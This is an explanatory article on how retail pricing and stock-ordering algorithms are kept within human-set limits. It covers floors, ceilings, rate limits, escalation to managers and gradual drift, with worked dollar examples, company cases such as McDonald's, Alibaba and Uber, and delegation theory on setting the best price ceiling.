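# Pricing and inventory algorithms that act within limits: guardrails, escalation to people and unnoticed drift

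## What does it mean for a pricing or stock algorithm to act within limits?

A pricing algorithm is software that recommends or sets the price of a good, using data on past sales, costs, stock and competitors' prices. A replenishment algorithm is software that recommends or places orders for new stock. Large sellers use both because they have more prices and orders to set than their staff could work out by hand. According to Walmart's *New tech better outcomes* (2024), a single store carries over 120,000 products and has thousands of price updates every week. Companies have used pricing software for decades, and newer machine-learning tools help it find patterns in sales and predict demand, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*.

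A pricing or stock algorithm acts within limits when it makes its own decisions under rules set by the firm, such as a lowest and a highest price, a ban on certain changes, and a list of cases that a person must decide. Firms rarely let these algorithms act without such rules.

### How the software chooses a price

A pricing algorithm repeatedly estimates how sales respond to price, chooses a price, records what sells, and revises the estimate. The estimate is usually a price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity sold divided by the percentage change in price. If the elasticity is 2 (economists often drop the minus sign), raising the price by 1% reduces the quantity sold by about 2%. The other important quantity is the margin, which is the price minus the unit cost, stated either in dollars or as a share of the price.

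Suppose an item costs a shop $10 a unit and usually sells for $20, with average sales of 100 units a week. Its margin is $10, or 50% of the price, and it earns the shop $1,000 a week before overheads. Suppose also that its elasticity is 2 at every price. Weekly sales at a price p are then 100 × (20/p)², and weekly profit is (p − 10) times that number. Profit is highest when the price is the unit cost times e/(e − 1), where e is the elasticity. For e = 2, the most profitable price is $20, which is the usual price.

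The formula is very sensitive to the estimate, though. If a few odd weeks lead the software to estimate an elasticity of 1.5, it will choose a price of $30, customers will buy about 44 units, and profit will fall to about $889. An estimate of 1.2 produces a price of $60 and a profit of about $556. At an estimate of 1 or less, calculated profit keeps rising with the price, so there is no best price, and only a limit from outside the calculation will stop the software from raising it. Estimates that far off may not be rare. A product that averages 100 sales a week may sell 85 one week and 115 the next for reasons unrelated to price, and a new product has only a few weeks of sales to go on.

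### How the software chooses an order

A replenishment algorithm forecasts demand, sets a target stock level and orders the difference between the target and what the shop already has. The target includes safety stock, extra units held in case demand exceeds the forecast or a delivery comes late. If the shop orders an item once a week and the goods arrive the next morning, each order has to cover one week. If the forecast for that week is 100 units and the safety stock is 40, the target is 140, so a shop with 55 units left orders 85.

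If the shop orders too little, it loses $10 of margin for every customer who finds the shelf empty. Excess stock ties up $10 a unit and often ends in a clearance sale. Each algorithm's mistakes also affect the other. If the pricing software raises the price to $30 and sales drop to 44, replenishment software that still forecasts sales of 100 will buy 56 units too many.

### Four degrees of autonomy

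How much such mistakes matter depends on what has to happen before a calculated price reaches the shelf. Suppose the software calculates on Monday morning that the $20 item should cost $21.

| Degree of autonomy | What the software does | The price if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Shows $21 on a screen; a manager enters it or doesn't | $20 |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the change and makes it once a manager agrees | $20 |
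| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the change for Tuesday; a manager may stop it | $21 from Tuesday |
| Acts alone within limits | Makes the change at once, because $21 is in the permitted range | $21 |

The most important difference, shown in the last column, is what happens when a manager isn't paying attention. The old price stays in place under the two more cautious arrangements, while the new one takes effect under the other two. But a firm's practice can differ from its official arrangement, as when a manager approves 400 changes with one click and doesn't use the power to refuse them.

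### Who uses these systems in 2026

McDonald's pricing tool is the best-documented case of software that officially only recommends. Reuters's *Inside McDonald's push to have AI price your Big Mac* (29 September 2026) describes an engine that analyses millions of daily transactions and produces an "optimal price" for each menu item at each of nearly 14,000 US restaurants. An outside firm, Tiger Analytics, runs the platform, which gives franchisees (the independent owners who run restaurants under the brand) guidance at least three times a year. McDonald's replied that the tool "does not set or change prices" and that franchisees decide what to charge and whether to use the recommendations, according to a statement quoted in Modern Retail's *Pricing tactics come under scrutiny in the age of AI*.

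Five owners told Reuters that the company had pressured them to use the tools, and some described phone calls from corporate officers after they strayed from the recommended prices. One former owner said she had felt no compulsion. These six people are a very small, non-random sample of owners, but the documents are consistent with what the five said. Since January McDonald's has required franchisees to be "constructively engaging" with its approved pricing consultant and tools, and a company document from June records owners' deviations from the recommendations in detail. Chris Kempczinski, the chief executive, told investors in August that "pricing non-compliance in certain cases is part of those conversations", referring to the company's reviews of its franchisees. McDonald's has announced both that franchisees continue to set their own prices and that it will "holistically assess the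 outcomes" from January 2026.

In *Reinventing the McRipoff* (2026), the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative set McDonald's denial beside an executive's remark to investors in 2023 that the tools let the company "price at a level that the consumer will accept". The remark describes the aim of the recommendations but doesn't establish who makes the final pricing decision.

The company's account and the Reuters investigation can both be right on the narrower question of who decides. Franchisees formally decide, but they may face consequences for rejecting a recommended price. If those consequences are serious enough, a recommendation starts to work like a price that takes effect unless someone objects. A count of how often franchisees charge a different price would help more than further statements from either side, and McDonald's could produce one from the deviations it already records.

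Walmart's digital shelf labels, electronic tags that replace paper ones, display only prices that its central pricing process has already approved, according to the company's *Low prices. Quality goods. Always*, which also says that machine learning supports pricing decisions "within established controls". In IBTimes UK's *Walmart Rolling Out Digital Shelf Labels in Thousands of Stores*, the company says that staff oversee all price changes. These statements could mean that a person looks at each new price, or that people approve a set of rules and the software uses them to price thousands of goods. The second arrangement would be an algorithm that acts alone within limits.

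Electronic shelf labels have drawn most of the public suspicion, more so since Walmart planned to have them in all its US stores by the end of 2026, as Modern Retail's *‘It’s not our approach’* (2026) reported. The evidence so far doesn't support critics' fear that prices will jump whenever demand does. The Los Angeles Times cites researchers who followed an unnamed grocery chain and found "virtually no surge pricing" after it installed the labels, and a manager at Relex Solutions, which sells retail software, said that shops typically update electronic prices on a regular schedule, often weekly. Still, paper tags limited how often prices changed without any written rule, because someone had to walk the aisle and replace them. With electronic labels, any such limit has to come from a rule.

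Clothing and beauty brands use similar software to plan markdowns, the price cuts that clear stock. Reuters' *AI tools help brands curb Black Friday deals, from clothes to skincare* (2026), published in November, quotes Gap as using a vendor's tools for "more informed markdown decisions". Kapnova, another vendor, said its tools had advised a large beauty brand to cut a planned 40% Black Friday discount to 30%. On the $20 item, that change would raise the sale price from $12 to $14 and double the margin from $2 to $4, so the deeper discount would have to sell twice as many units to earn the same profit. In all these cases the software recommends and people at the brand decide. The information comes largely from the five vendors Reuters interviewed, who benefit if their advice appears to work; more than a dozen brands did not respond to requests for comment.

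McDonald's, Walmart and Gap don't describe their pricing software as acting unless a person vetoes it. Evidence of software that acts entirely alone is patchier than the talk about it suggests. *Your AI is already setting prices* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026), an opinion article by two private-equity investors and a professor who advises on pricing, argues that the newest systems act instead of making recommendations. It describes an unnamed fashion platform that made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Reviewing them all at one minute each would occupy about 35 people full time, so it is hard to see how people could have approved each one. Amazon also changes prices often enough to suggest that people don't approve every change. Decodo, a web-data company, counted over 116,000 price changes there in its tracking period, 69% more than at the retailer with the second-highest count, according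 to WCPO, a local television station in Ohio. But the count doesn't show who or what made the changes. Since 2025, developers have also let language models, the software behind chatbots, run small shops.

Stock software attracts less attention. Walmart has managed inventory with its own machine-learning software since about 2019, and Dick's Sporting Goods and Ross Stores have used weather-forecasting tools to plan stock for at least two years, according to Head Topics' *AI pricing tools push brands to cut Black Friday discounts, protect margins* (2026), a machine-assisted rewrite of the Reuters story.

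In a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries by the consulting company Simon-Kucher, 28% said they used AI software for "real-time price optimization", according to the Los Angeles Times. Those respondents could be using software that changes prices itself or software that sends suggestions to a manager, so the figure is a measure of how common the tools are but weak evidence of how autonomous they are.

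### Guardrails, escalation and drift

A guardrail is a rule set by people that restricts what the algorithm may do on its own. Some guardrails are hard limits, which the algorithm cannot cross because the system blocks or corrects the action. If the shop sets a ceiling of $25 for the example item and the software calculates $30, the customer pays $25. Other guardrails are soft limits, which can be crossed but trigger a warning or require approval. For example, the shop might allow any price up to $22 and hold anything higher until a manager approves it.

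Holding it for the manager is an escalation, meaning that the algorithm passes a decision to a person because a stated condition is met. The condition can also concern stock, such as an order for more than 300 units. An override occurs when a person replaces the algorithm's price or order with another. A McDonald's franchisee who charges less than the recommended price is overriding the engine, and the "deviations" in the company's records are a log of overrides.

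Guardrails can be very specific. McDonald's gave its pricing engine a rule against raising ice cream and drink prices in summer, according to UA.News' *McDonald’s in the U.S. Has Begun Using AI to Set Menu Prices*, which relays the Reuters findings. Other guardrails restrict what information can be used to set prices. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, has promised that the company will not "set different prices based on who you are or the time of day", according to Modern Retail.

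Some limits are needed for reasons that do not appear in sales data. George Michell, a franchisee in Connecticut, alleges in a lawsuit that the McDonald's tool suggested in 2023 that he charge about $18 for a Big Mac meal at a restaurant off a state turnpike. McDonald's disputes the suit, and Reuters could not establish what the tool had recommended. The price caused widespread outrage online, but Michell said in his court filing that it "caused no loss of sales" at the restaurant. If so, the restaurant's sales data would not have shown a reason to lower the price. Any damage was to the brand, and a person would have had to foresee it and set a ceiling.

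Limits are most effective against large single errors, where one decision is plainly wrong and a simple comparison can catch it. If a misplaced decimal point turns a $20 price into $2, a floor of $12 blocks the change. Similarly, an order for 1,000 units instead of 100 exceeds the cap of 300.

Drift is harder to catch. It is a gradual loss of fit between the system's decisions and what its owner wants, in which no single decision looks wrong. Suppose the shop sets a price floor of $12 and forbids price changes of more than 5% in a week, and the software lowers the price by 2% a week. After 20 weeks the item costs $13.35, and the software has broken neither limit. At an elasticity of 2, the shop now sells about 224 units a week. Revenue has risen by half, from $2,000 to about $3,000, but profit has fallen by a quarter, to about $750. A manager who watches only units or revenue will have seen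 20 weeks of steady improvement. Drift can also happen when the price doesn't change. If the supplier raises the unit cost to $12 and the software keeps the price at $20, the price is $4 below the best one and the shop makes about $33 a week less profit than it could.

The fashion platform that Candelon and colleagues describe would be a large-scale case of this kind. Its margins rose 8% in 21 days, and three months later its sales were down 40%. This is weak evidence because they do not name the firm or offer a comparison group, and a change of season alone can move fashion sales a lot. But it does illustrate why a good first month is not enough to judge an algorithm by.

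"What its owner wants" is also unclear when there is more than one owner. Reuters explains that McDonald's headquarters earns most of its money from a percentage of its franchisees' revenue, while the franchisees pay wages and rent out of what remains. In recent months the engine has recommended more cautious prices, including some cuts, and franchisees have objected. On the example item, a cut from $20 to $15 raises weekly revenue from $2,000 to about $2,667 but lowers profit from $1,000 to about $889. The cut helps an owner who takes a share of the revenue and hurts one who lives on the profit. Both prices are well within the floor and the ceiling, so checking them against the limits does not reveal which one is the error.

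## How are hard limits built into the system?

A hard limit is usually a few lines of code that check the algorithm's price or order before the system carries it out. The code compares the price or order with a stored number, and the system then uses either the original result or a replacement. The check works the same way whether the price came from a simple formula or a language model, so a firm can change its pricing software and keep its limits. Someone has to choose both the stored numbers and the replacements, and the choice of replacement can change the price just as much as the choice of stored number.

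### Limits on the price

The simplest hard limit is a fixed floor L and ceiling U, so the price p must satisfy L ≤ p ≤ U. For the $20 example item, L could be $12 and U $25. These limits don't depend on sales records or competitors' prices, so they keep working when that data is wrong. But they go out of date. If the supplier raises the unit cost to $13, a $12 floor lets the software sell at a loss.

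A margin floor is a minimum price that rises and falls with the unit cost. If c is the unit cost and m is the smallest acceptable margin as a share of the price, the price p must satisfy p ≥ c/(1 − m). With a 25% margin, a cost of $10 gives a floor of 10/0.75, or $13.33, and a cost of $13 raises it to $17.33. It is easy to add 25% to the $10 cost by mistake, but that gives only $12.50, which is a margin of 20%. If a clerk types $1 instead of $10 in the cost record, the margin floor drops to $1.33, so the shop has a good reason to keep the fixed floor too.

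A rate limit restricts how far the price may move in one step. If r is the largest permitted change, today's price must lie between (1 − r) and (1 + r) times yesterday's. With r at 5% a day, an item that cost $20 yesterday can cost anything from $19 to $21 today. The main benefit is that a manager may have time to notice a mistake. If a bad estimate leads the software to calculate $30, the price takes nine days to get there.

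A rate limit doesn't cap the total price change, because each day's limit is based on the previous day's price. After n increases of up to r each, the price can reach (1 + r)ⁿ times its starting value. At 5% a day for 30 days, the $20 item can reach $86, about 4.3 times its original price (1.05³⁰). Cuts of 2% a day over the same period lower its price to $10.91, about 55% of the original (0.98³⁰), and the shop then earns 91 cents on each sale.

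An anchored limit closes that gap by measuring the distance from a reference price R instead of yesterday's price. The rule is (1 − k)R ≤ p ≤ (1 + k)R, where p is the new price and k is the largest permitted distance as a fraction of R. With R at $20 and k at 25%, the price must stay between $15 and $25. Daily rises of 5% from $20 stop at $25 on the fifth day, and daily cuts of 2% stop at $15 on the fifteenth.

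If R never changes, the anchored limit is just another fixed floor and ceiling and will go out of date in the same way. But if the system resets R to the current price at the start of each month, the price can rise by 25% a month, from $20 to $25, then $31.25, then $39.06, so the increases still compound, only more slowly. A safer reference is one that the algorithm's own prices don't affect, such as the manufacturer's list price or a figure that a manager reviews twice a year.

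A firm can also limit price changes to, for example, n in any period of w days. With one change a week and a 5% rate limit, the software can make at most five changes in 30 days, so the $20 item can reach $25.53 instead of $86. This slows compounding but doesn't stop it, since 52 weekly rises of 5% would still bring the price to about $253. The limit also keeps a wrong price on the shelf for a week unless the firm exempts corrections by staff.

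### Limits on orders, on spending and on the whole system

A cap Q on the order quantity limits each order to q = min(S − x, Q), where S is the target stock and x is the stock on hand. A cap of 300 has no effect on the shop's usual order of 85 units (a target of 140 less 55 in stock). If a data error multiplies the weekly forecast by ten, the target becomes 1,040 and the calculated order 985. The cap reduces the order to 300, so the shop spends $3,000 on stock instead of $9,850. Like a rate limit, the cap applies to one step at a time, so software that may order every day could still order 2,100 units a week.

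A cap on total spending guards against errors that are small for each item but affect many items at once. The sum of cost times quantity over all orders must not exceed a budget B. Take a shop with 200 items like this one, which normally orders about 100 units of each a week for a total of $200,000. Its software treats a holiday rush as ordinary demand and orders 160 units of everything. Each order is well below the cap of 300, but the total is $320,000, and a budget of $250,000 blocks it. The shop then needs a rule for what to cut. It could shrink every order to 125 units, or fill the highest-margin orders first and leave some shelves empty.

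The bluntest limit is a stop switch, which suspends the algorithm for every item at once. While the switch is on, the system keeps each price at its last value and orders no stock. A person can turn it on, or the system can do so automatically when, for example, more than a tenth of calculated prices breach a limit on the same night. Freezing prices prevents new errors but keeps any wrong prices that customers already see, so some firms may prefer to return to the last price list that a manager approved. If orders stay stopped, a shop with 140 units that sells 100 a week will run out in about ten days.

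### What the system does when a calculation breaches a limit

When the algorithm calculates a price or order quantity outside a hard limit, a separate rule has to determine what the system does instead. There are three common choices. The system can move to the nearest allowed value, which engineers call clipping or projection. It can reject the calculation and keep the last value. Or it can stop and escalate the case to a person.

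The table compares moving to the nearest allowed value with keeping the last one, for an item at $20 with a floor of $12 and a ceiling of $25. The dollar amounts in brackets are weekly profits.

| What happened | Calculated price | Nearest allowed price | Last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software estimates an elasticity of 1.5, but the true value is 2 | $30 | $25 ($960) | $20 ($1,000) |
| The software estimates an elasticity of 1.5 and is right | $30 | $25 ($1,073) | $20 ($1,000) |
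| The unit cost rises to $13 | $26 | $25 ($768) | $20 ($700) |
| Someone misplaces a decimal point | $2 | $12 ($556) | $20 ($1,000) |

Moving to the nearest allowed price makes sense if the calculated change is in the right direction but the wrong size, which is often true when costs or demand have really changed. It works poorly when the calculated price is nonsense, because the system then charges the most extreme price the limits permit. In the decimal point example, the floor prevents a sale at $2, but the shop still loses almost half its profit.

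Keeping the last price protects the shop from absurd results, but the price can get stuck. Suppose the shop charges $20 and has a 5% daily rate limit and no ceiling. The best price is $30, and the software calculates $30 every morning. A system that moves to the nearest allowed price reaches $30 after nine days, while one that rejects every breach stays at $20.

Escalation lets a person find out which of these situations has arisen. Until the person answers, the default action determines what customers pay. A firm can also combine the responses. For example, the system could automatically lower a calculated price of $26 to $25, but keep the old price and alert a manager if the calculated price is $2.

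Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) made this choice part of a market experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. They recruited 966 people online to play sellers in 483 fixed pairs. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, and supplying the product cost nothing. In each period the seller with the lower price sold one unit, and a random draw settled ties. Participants built pricing rules instead of setting prices themselves. They used a dashboard modelled on "repricers", the software that small sellers on Amazon and similar sites use to react to competitors.

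Each rule had a starting price, a response to winning the last sale and a response to losing it. Participants also had to choose whether, if the rule produced a price above 10 or below 2, it would set the price to the maximum, set it to the minimum or keep the current price. The two rules then took turns adjusting prices for 50 periods. Afterwards the participants saw the results and could revise their rules. Each pair played five games.

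What a seller does when its pricing rule would break a limit can matter a great deal. Suppose two sellers have a floor of 2 and a ceiling of 10, and each always charges 1 less than the other's last price, so the price falls step by step towards 2. If both default to the minimum, they end up at 2 and share the sales. If both stay at their current price, the slower seller gets stuck at 3 and the one that reached 2 first makes every sale. If both jump to the maximum, a seller that can't go any lower returns to 10 and the undercutting starts again, which produces an average selling price of about 5.1 over each cycle.

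Commercial repricers offer this kind of jump. Hillenbrand and colleagues cite Alpha Repricer's "Yo-Yo Repricing", which resets a price automatically once it reaches the seller's minimum. Their experiment had six versions of the dashboard. In the version that offered undercutting with a reset to the maximum as a ready-made option, it made up 30% of the rules. Participants in the other versions rarely built it themselves, even when a note above the dashboard recommended resetting to the maximum.

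The average selling price with the plain dashboard was 3.43. A written warning about price wars raised it by 0.70, and the same warning with a menu of three ready-made rules raised it by 0.83. A warning with a single one-click option, which started at 10 and then matched the other seller, had the largest effect, at 1.85. A chatbot that gave neutral advice made no clear difference, and adding a chatbot told to promote cooperative pricing to the written warning did not raise prices further. When the researchers paired rules from the four versions with warnings with rules from the plain dashboard, prices were still 0.30 to 0.63 higher than when both rules came from the plain dashboard. Agreement between two sellers who had seen the same advice therefore explains only part of the effect.

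The permitted range was 2 to 10 in every version, yet buyers paid about 50% more under the most effective version than under the plain one. With limits that wide, the price level depended almost entirely on the rules inside them. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the boundary choice, because participants chose the boundary themselves, along with everything else. Higher starting prices explain much of the difference between versions, and less aggressive undercutting explains some of the rest. The participants also weren't professional sellers, although choosing a few rules on a dashboard is close to what a small online seller does.

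The researchers also had language models design the rules. Rules from Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than rules from people using the plain dashboard. Rules from GLM-5 with its reasoning mode on produced higher prices than those from any group of people. Most of the models tended to write rules that started with a high price and matched the competitor's, so prices within the same limits would differ considerably depending on which person or model wrote the rules.

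The response to a breach can also differ for increases and decreases. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe a US Department of Justice allegation that RealPage's software, which recommends rents to landlords, had a "governor" that passed increases on in full but replaced decreases with a lagged average. Suppose the calculated best price for the $20 item alternates between $22 and $18. If the system accepts every rise and halves every fall, it charges $22 and $20, which average $21, while the calculated prices average $20. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would allow the governor as long as it treats rises and falls alike and users can set it themselves.

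### When two limits conflict

Most firms will want several limits on the same price. If at least one price satisfies all of them, and the system always moves to the nearest allowed value, the order of the checks makes no difference. The order matters when no price satisfies them all.

Suppose a markdown has brought the example item to $14 when the supplier raises the unit cost from $10 to $12. The 25% margin floor now requires at least $16, but the 5% rate limit allows at most $14.70. No price meets both limits, so the result depends on how the system applies them, whatever price the algorithm calculates. If the system applies the rate limit first and the margin floor last, the customer pays $16, a rise of 14% in a day. In the opposite order, the customer pays $14.70 and the shop's margin is 18%. If the system instead rejects any price that breaks either limit, the price stays at $14 and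 the margin is only 14%.

When limits conflict, the last check to run determines the price, and a programmer may have set the order without anyone discussing it. The firm would do better to rank the limits deliberately and run the most important one last. A legal cap should probably come after the firm's own rules about margins and smooth prices. The system can also easily detect when no price satisfies every limit, which is a sensible reason to escalate.

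The order in which limits are applied can matter even when they don't conflict, if they trigger different responses. Suppose the last price was $24.50 and the software calculates $30. A ceiling lowers any higher price to $25, and a rate limit rejects any change above 5%. If the ceiling comes first, the price becomes $25, a 2% rise that the rate limit allows. If the rate limit comes first, it rejects the 22% rise and the price stays at $24.50. Rounding can also break a limit if it comes afterwards. A shop that applies the $13.33 margin floor and then rounds down to a price ending in 99 cents will charge $12.99, at a margin of 23%.

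### A system with published limits

In *AIGP*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the exact limits of a pricing system. Their employer, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, uses it on Tao Factory, a marketplace where the platform has full control over prices. AIGP is a language model that reads sales figures, competitors' statistics, product descriptions and reviews, and decides how to change the discount on each new product. It handles about 200,000 products a night, and the new prices take effect the next day, so each product's price can change only once a day.

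The system works with a discount rate d, the price as a share of the original listing price. A rate of 1.0 means full price and 0.5 means half price. Each night the model chooses a change a, so that the new rate is yesterday's rate plus a. Two hard limits apply:

- the daily change must satisfy −0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2;
- the resulting rate must satisfy 0.5 ≤ d ≤ 1.0.

If the model's choice breaks either limit, the system replaces it with the nearest allowed value before the price goes live. For example, a product at 0.6 can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches half price, so its permitted changes run from −0.1 to 0.2. If the model chooses −0.3, the system applies −0.1. The two limits cannot conflict, because yesterday's rate was already between 0.5 and 1.0 and keeping it satisfies both.

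Ma and colleagues also applied the limits during training. They discarded examples with forbidden price changes, and checked candidate changes against the same rules when teaching the model which of two prices was better. This training should make the model choose forbidden prices less often. If it still chooses one, the projection step at the end corrects it.

The price can fall from full to half in no less than three days. The rate drops from 1.0 to 0.8, then to 0.6, then to 0.5, the lower limit. For a product listed at $20, the customer pays $16, $12 and then $10. A team that reviews prices once a week could easily miss the fall and find the product already at its lowest permitted price.

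The paper describes the daily limit as a maximum fluctuation of 20%, but the limit is 20 percentage points of the listing price, so a discounted product's price can change by more than 20% in a day. A fall in the rate from 0.7 to 0.5 cuts the price customers pay by 29%, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 increases it by 40%. The lower limit on the rate is an anchored limit that uses the listing price as its reference. Ma and colleagues say that it protects minimum profit margins, and it may for many products, but only a limit based on unit cost would guarantee them. Half of the example item's listing price is exactly its unit cost, so the shop would earn nothing at that price.

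Alibaba tested AIGP online for more than 60 days, randomly dividing about 200,000 products between pricing models. Compared with the company's existing model, which predicts how sales respond to price, AIGP raised the total value of goods sold in a product's first 14 days by 13.2%. It also raised return on investment by 7.6% and the share of products that reached their joint sales and return targets by 8.2%. AIGP made fewer very large price changes than the production models and more changes below 0.04.

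Random assignment and the number of products make this good evidence that AIGP is the better pricing model, at least over two weeks, although the authors work for the company and give no margins of error. It is very little evidence of what the limits contributed, because no group of products had the same model without them. The paper also doesn't report the binding rate, the share of the algorithm's decisions that a hard limit changed. The preference for small changes suggests that the daily limit rarely had any effect, but Alibaba could find out by counting the projections.

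A further test does give a reason to restrict large changes. It measured how often a model preferred an expert's price change to an altered version of it. For the model that scores prices during training, accuracy was 97.5% overall but 91.2% for changes of 0.15 or more. The full AIGP system's accuracy fell less, from 96.9% to 94.1%. Changes this large are rare in the historical data, so there are few examples to learn from, and the same will be true of most systems that learn from a firm's own records.

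### A limit imposed from outside

Governments can also require hard limits. In July 2014 the ride-hailing company Uber agreed with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to cap its prices in emergencies. Uber's software uses "surge pricing", which multiplies the normal fare when demand is high, and critics had accused the company of price gouging during Hurricane Sandy. The three-year agreement applied a state price-gouging law passed in the late 1970s in response to rising heating-oil prices, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*.

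The agreement gave Uber's programmers a number to put into the code, which a law against gouging doesn't do. Schneiderman said it provided Uber "with clarity from government", according to City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*. During an emergency, Uber had to stay within the range of prices it had charged in the preceding 60 days, leaving out the three highest, according to Associated Press' *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014). The national policy that followed has almost the same formula. In Uber's *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters*, the company promises to exclude the three highest-priced non-emergency days of the preceding two months.

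The system can take the highest multiple of the normal fare on each ordinary day in the period and use the fourth-highest of these figures as the ceiling. If the top four days reached 4.5, 3.9, 3.2 and 2.8 times the normal fare, the ceiling is 2.8, and a ride that normally costs $20 can cost at most $56. Leaving out the top three days prevents a single unusual night from setting the limit.

Uber used the formula in January 2015, when a blizzard approached the north-eastern United States. The ceiling was 2.8 times the normal price in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, according to Fortune (2015). Its competitor Lyft announced a fixed ceiling of double the usual price everywhere, which was easier for passengers to understand and stricter in those two cities.

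Uber anchors its price ceiling to a slow-moving reference, but that reference is the company's own past prices. Three very expensive nights in two months don't affect the ceiling, but a fourth raises it for the next storm. A city with frequent high surges therefore gets weaker protection than a city with few.

The ceiling also applies only during an "abnormal disruption of the market". *Emergency in New York?* (Snyder, 2014) lists severe weather, war, military action and anything else that leads the governor to declare a state of emergency. Surge pricing could continue on busy but ordinary nights such as New Year's Eve. Software that uses only data on ride requests and available drivers may be unable to distinguish a blizzard from New Year's Eve, so the ceiling takes effect only if someone sends the system a separate signal that an emergency has begun.

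## How wide should the limits be, and what happens when they are set badly?

Narrower limits block more of the software's mistakes, but also more of its good decisions. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s as the problem of delegation. In their models, a "principal", such as a chief executive, leaves a decision to a better-informed "agent", such as a manager, but restricts the choices because the agent wants something slightly different. In a shop with pricing software, the owner is the principal. The software has more sales data than the owner, but it may be optimizing for the wrong target, such as this month's revenue when the owner cares about profit over several years.

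*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits the economist Bengt Holmström with introducing, in 1977, the problem of how much freedom to give an agent. Holmström proved that in a simple setting the principal, who sets the limits, can do no better than to let the agent choose any value between a minimum and a maximum. A price floor and ceiling are limits of this kind, and his setting is simple enough to work out how high the ceiling should be.

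### The best ceiling in the simplest case

Suppose the right price t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the software has access to t, but it always calculates a price of t + b, where b is a fixed upward bias. The owner's loss is the squared error (p − t)², where p is the price customers pay. Without a limit, p is always t + b, so the loss is b².

Now the owner adds a ceiling c, and the system lowers any calculated price above c to c. If t is below c − b, the ceiling has no effect and the loss is still b². If t is above c − b, customers pay c and the loss is (c − t)². The expected loss is therefore

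L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − t)² dt, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

which works out to

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at the best ceiling, c = 1 − b. The calculated price exceeds that ceiling whenever t is above 1 − 2b, so the ceiling changes the price with probability 2b. This ceiling reduces the expected loss from b² to b² − 4b³/3.

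With b = 0.1, the best ceiling is 0.9. It binds 20% of the time and reduces the expected loss by 13%, from 0.0100 to about 0.0087.

If 0 stands for $15 and 1 for $25, the software's price is always $1 too high. The best ceiling is $24, which lowers the software's price whenever the right price is above $23. If the right price is $23, customers pay $24, as they would without the ceiling. If it is $24, they pay the right price, and if it is $25, they pay $1 too little. Across all right prices above $23, the ceiling cuts the average squared error by two-thirds. The overall reduction is much smaller because the other 80% of prices are still $1 too high.

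In the cases where the ceiling binds, the right price averages $24, the same as the ceiling. Ball and Gao give this equality as the general condition for the best ceiling, and it holds for many patterns of demand besides the uniform one. A shop can therefore check its ceiling by collecting the cases in which it changed the price and estimating afterwards what the best price would have been in each. If those prices average $27 and the ceiling is $24, the ceiling is too low.

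The table shows the expected loss at other ceilings when b is 0.1.

| Ceiling | In dollars | How often it binds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Never | 0.0100 |
| 1.0 | $25 | 10% | 0.0093 |
| 0.9 | $24 | 20% | 0.0087 |
| 0.8 | $23 | 30% | 0.0100 |
| 0.7 | $22 | 40% | 0.0153 |
| 0.5 | $20 | 60% | 0.0460 |

A ceiling that is $1 too low eliminates the benefit of having one, and a ceiling that is $4 too low makes the loss nearly five times what it would be with no ceiling. A ceiling that is too high is never worse than having none, so an owner who thinks the software's bias is small but isn't sure where to put the ceiling should set it on the high side.

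The limit should be tighter when the bias is larger. With a bias of b = 0.3, the best ceiling is 0.7, which binds 60% of the time and reduces the expected loss from 0.090 to 0.054. Once b reaches 0.5, the owner does best to ignore the software and always charge 0.5.

A well-set limit therefore binds sometimes. If the owner believes that the software's prices run a little high, a ceiling that has never changed a price is too high to correct them. It may still be worth having as protection against a misplaced decimal point, a kind of error that this model leaves out. Many firms will want both a wide limit that almost never binds, to catch disasters, and a narrower one that binds fairly often, to correct a known tendency.

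### Where the simple case breaks down

Some of the assumptions behind the formula c = 1 − b fit software badly. The most doubtful is that the owner can do nothing about the bias except set a limit. An owner who knew that every calculated price was $1 too high could subtract $1 and lose nothing. Delegation theory rules this out because a manager who expected the subtraction would ask for $1 more. Software with an outdated cost figure won't react that way, so correcting the figure is better than any ceiling. Software that learns by trial and error to raise revenue might, because asking for higher prices would get it closer to its goal. Limits are most useful for a bias that the owner suspects but can't measure or remove.

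The squared error also only approximates lost profit. For the example item, whose best price is $20, a price of $25 reduces weekly profit by $40 and a price of $15 reduces it by $111, although the squared error is the same for both. When pricing too low loses this much more profit than pricing too high, the ceiling should be somewhat higher than the formula suggests, and the floor deserves more attention.

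Later economists relaxed Holmström's assumptions about the bias and about how likely each price is. In 1991, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano let the bias change with the right answer. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano found that an interval is still best if the bias changes slowly, but that the principal should permit only two choices if it changes quickly. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) allowed for more general biases and showed that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. They applied the result to regulating a monopolist with private information, where the regulator's position is close to that of a shop owner whose software has more information about demand than the owner does.

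Their test uses a quantity called the backward bias, T(t) = F(t) × [a(t) − m(t)]. F(t) is the probability that the right price is t or less, a(t) is the price that the agent would choose, and m(t) is the average right price over all cases up to t. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates the result that the best rule is an interval or a single price if T is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. In the simple case above, T(t) = t(t + b − t/2) = t²/2 + bt, which is convex for any bias b.

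*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a small example of how a range of permitted prices can fail. On the dollar scale used here, the right price is $19 or $24, with equal probability, and the software calculates a price $1 too high, $20 or $25. A ceiling of $24 corrects the higher price but not the lower one, and no other ceiling does better. If the shop permits only $19 and $24, and the system picks whichever is nearer to the calculated price, the price is right every time. A short list of permitted prices can therefore work better than a range when demand has a few distinct states, such as ordinary weeks and holiday weeks.

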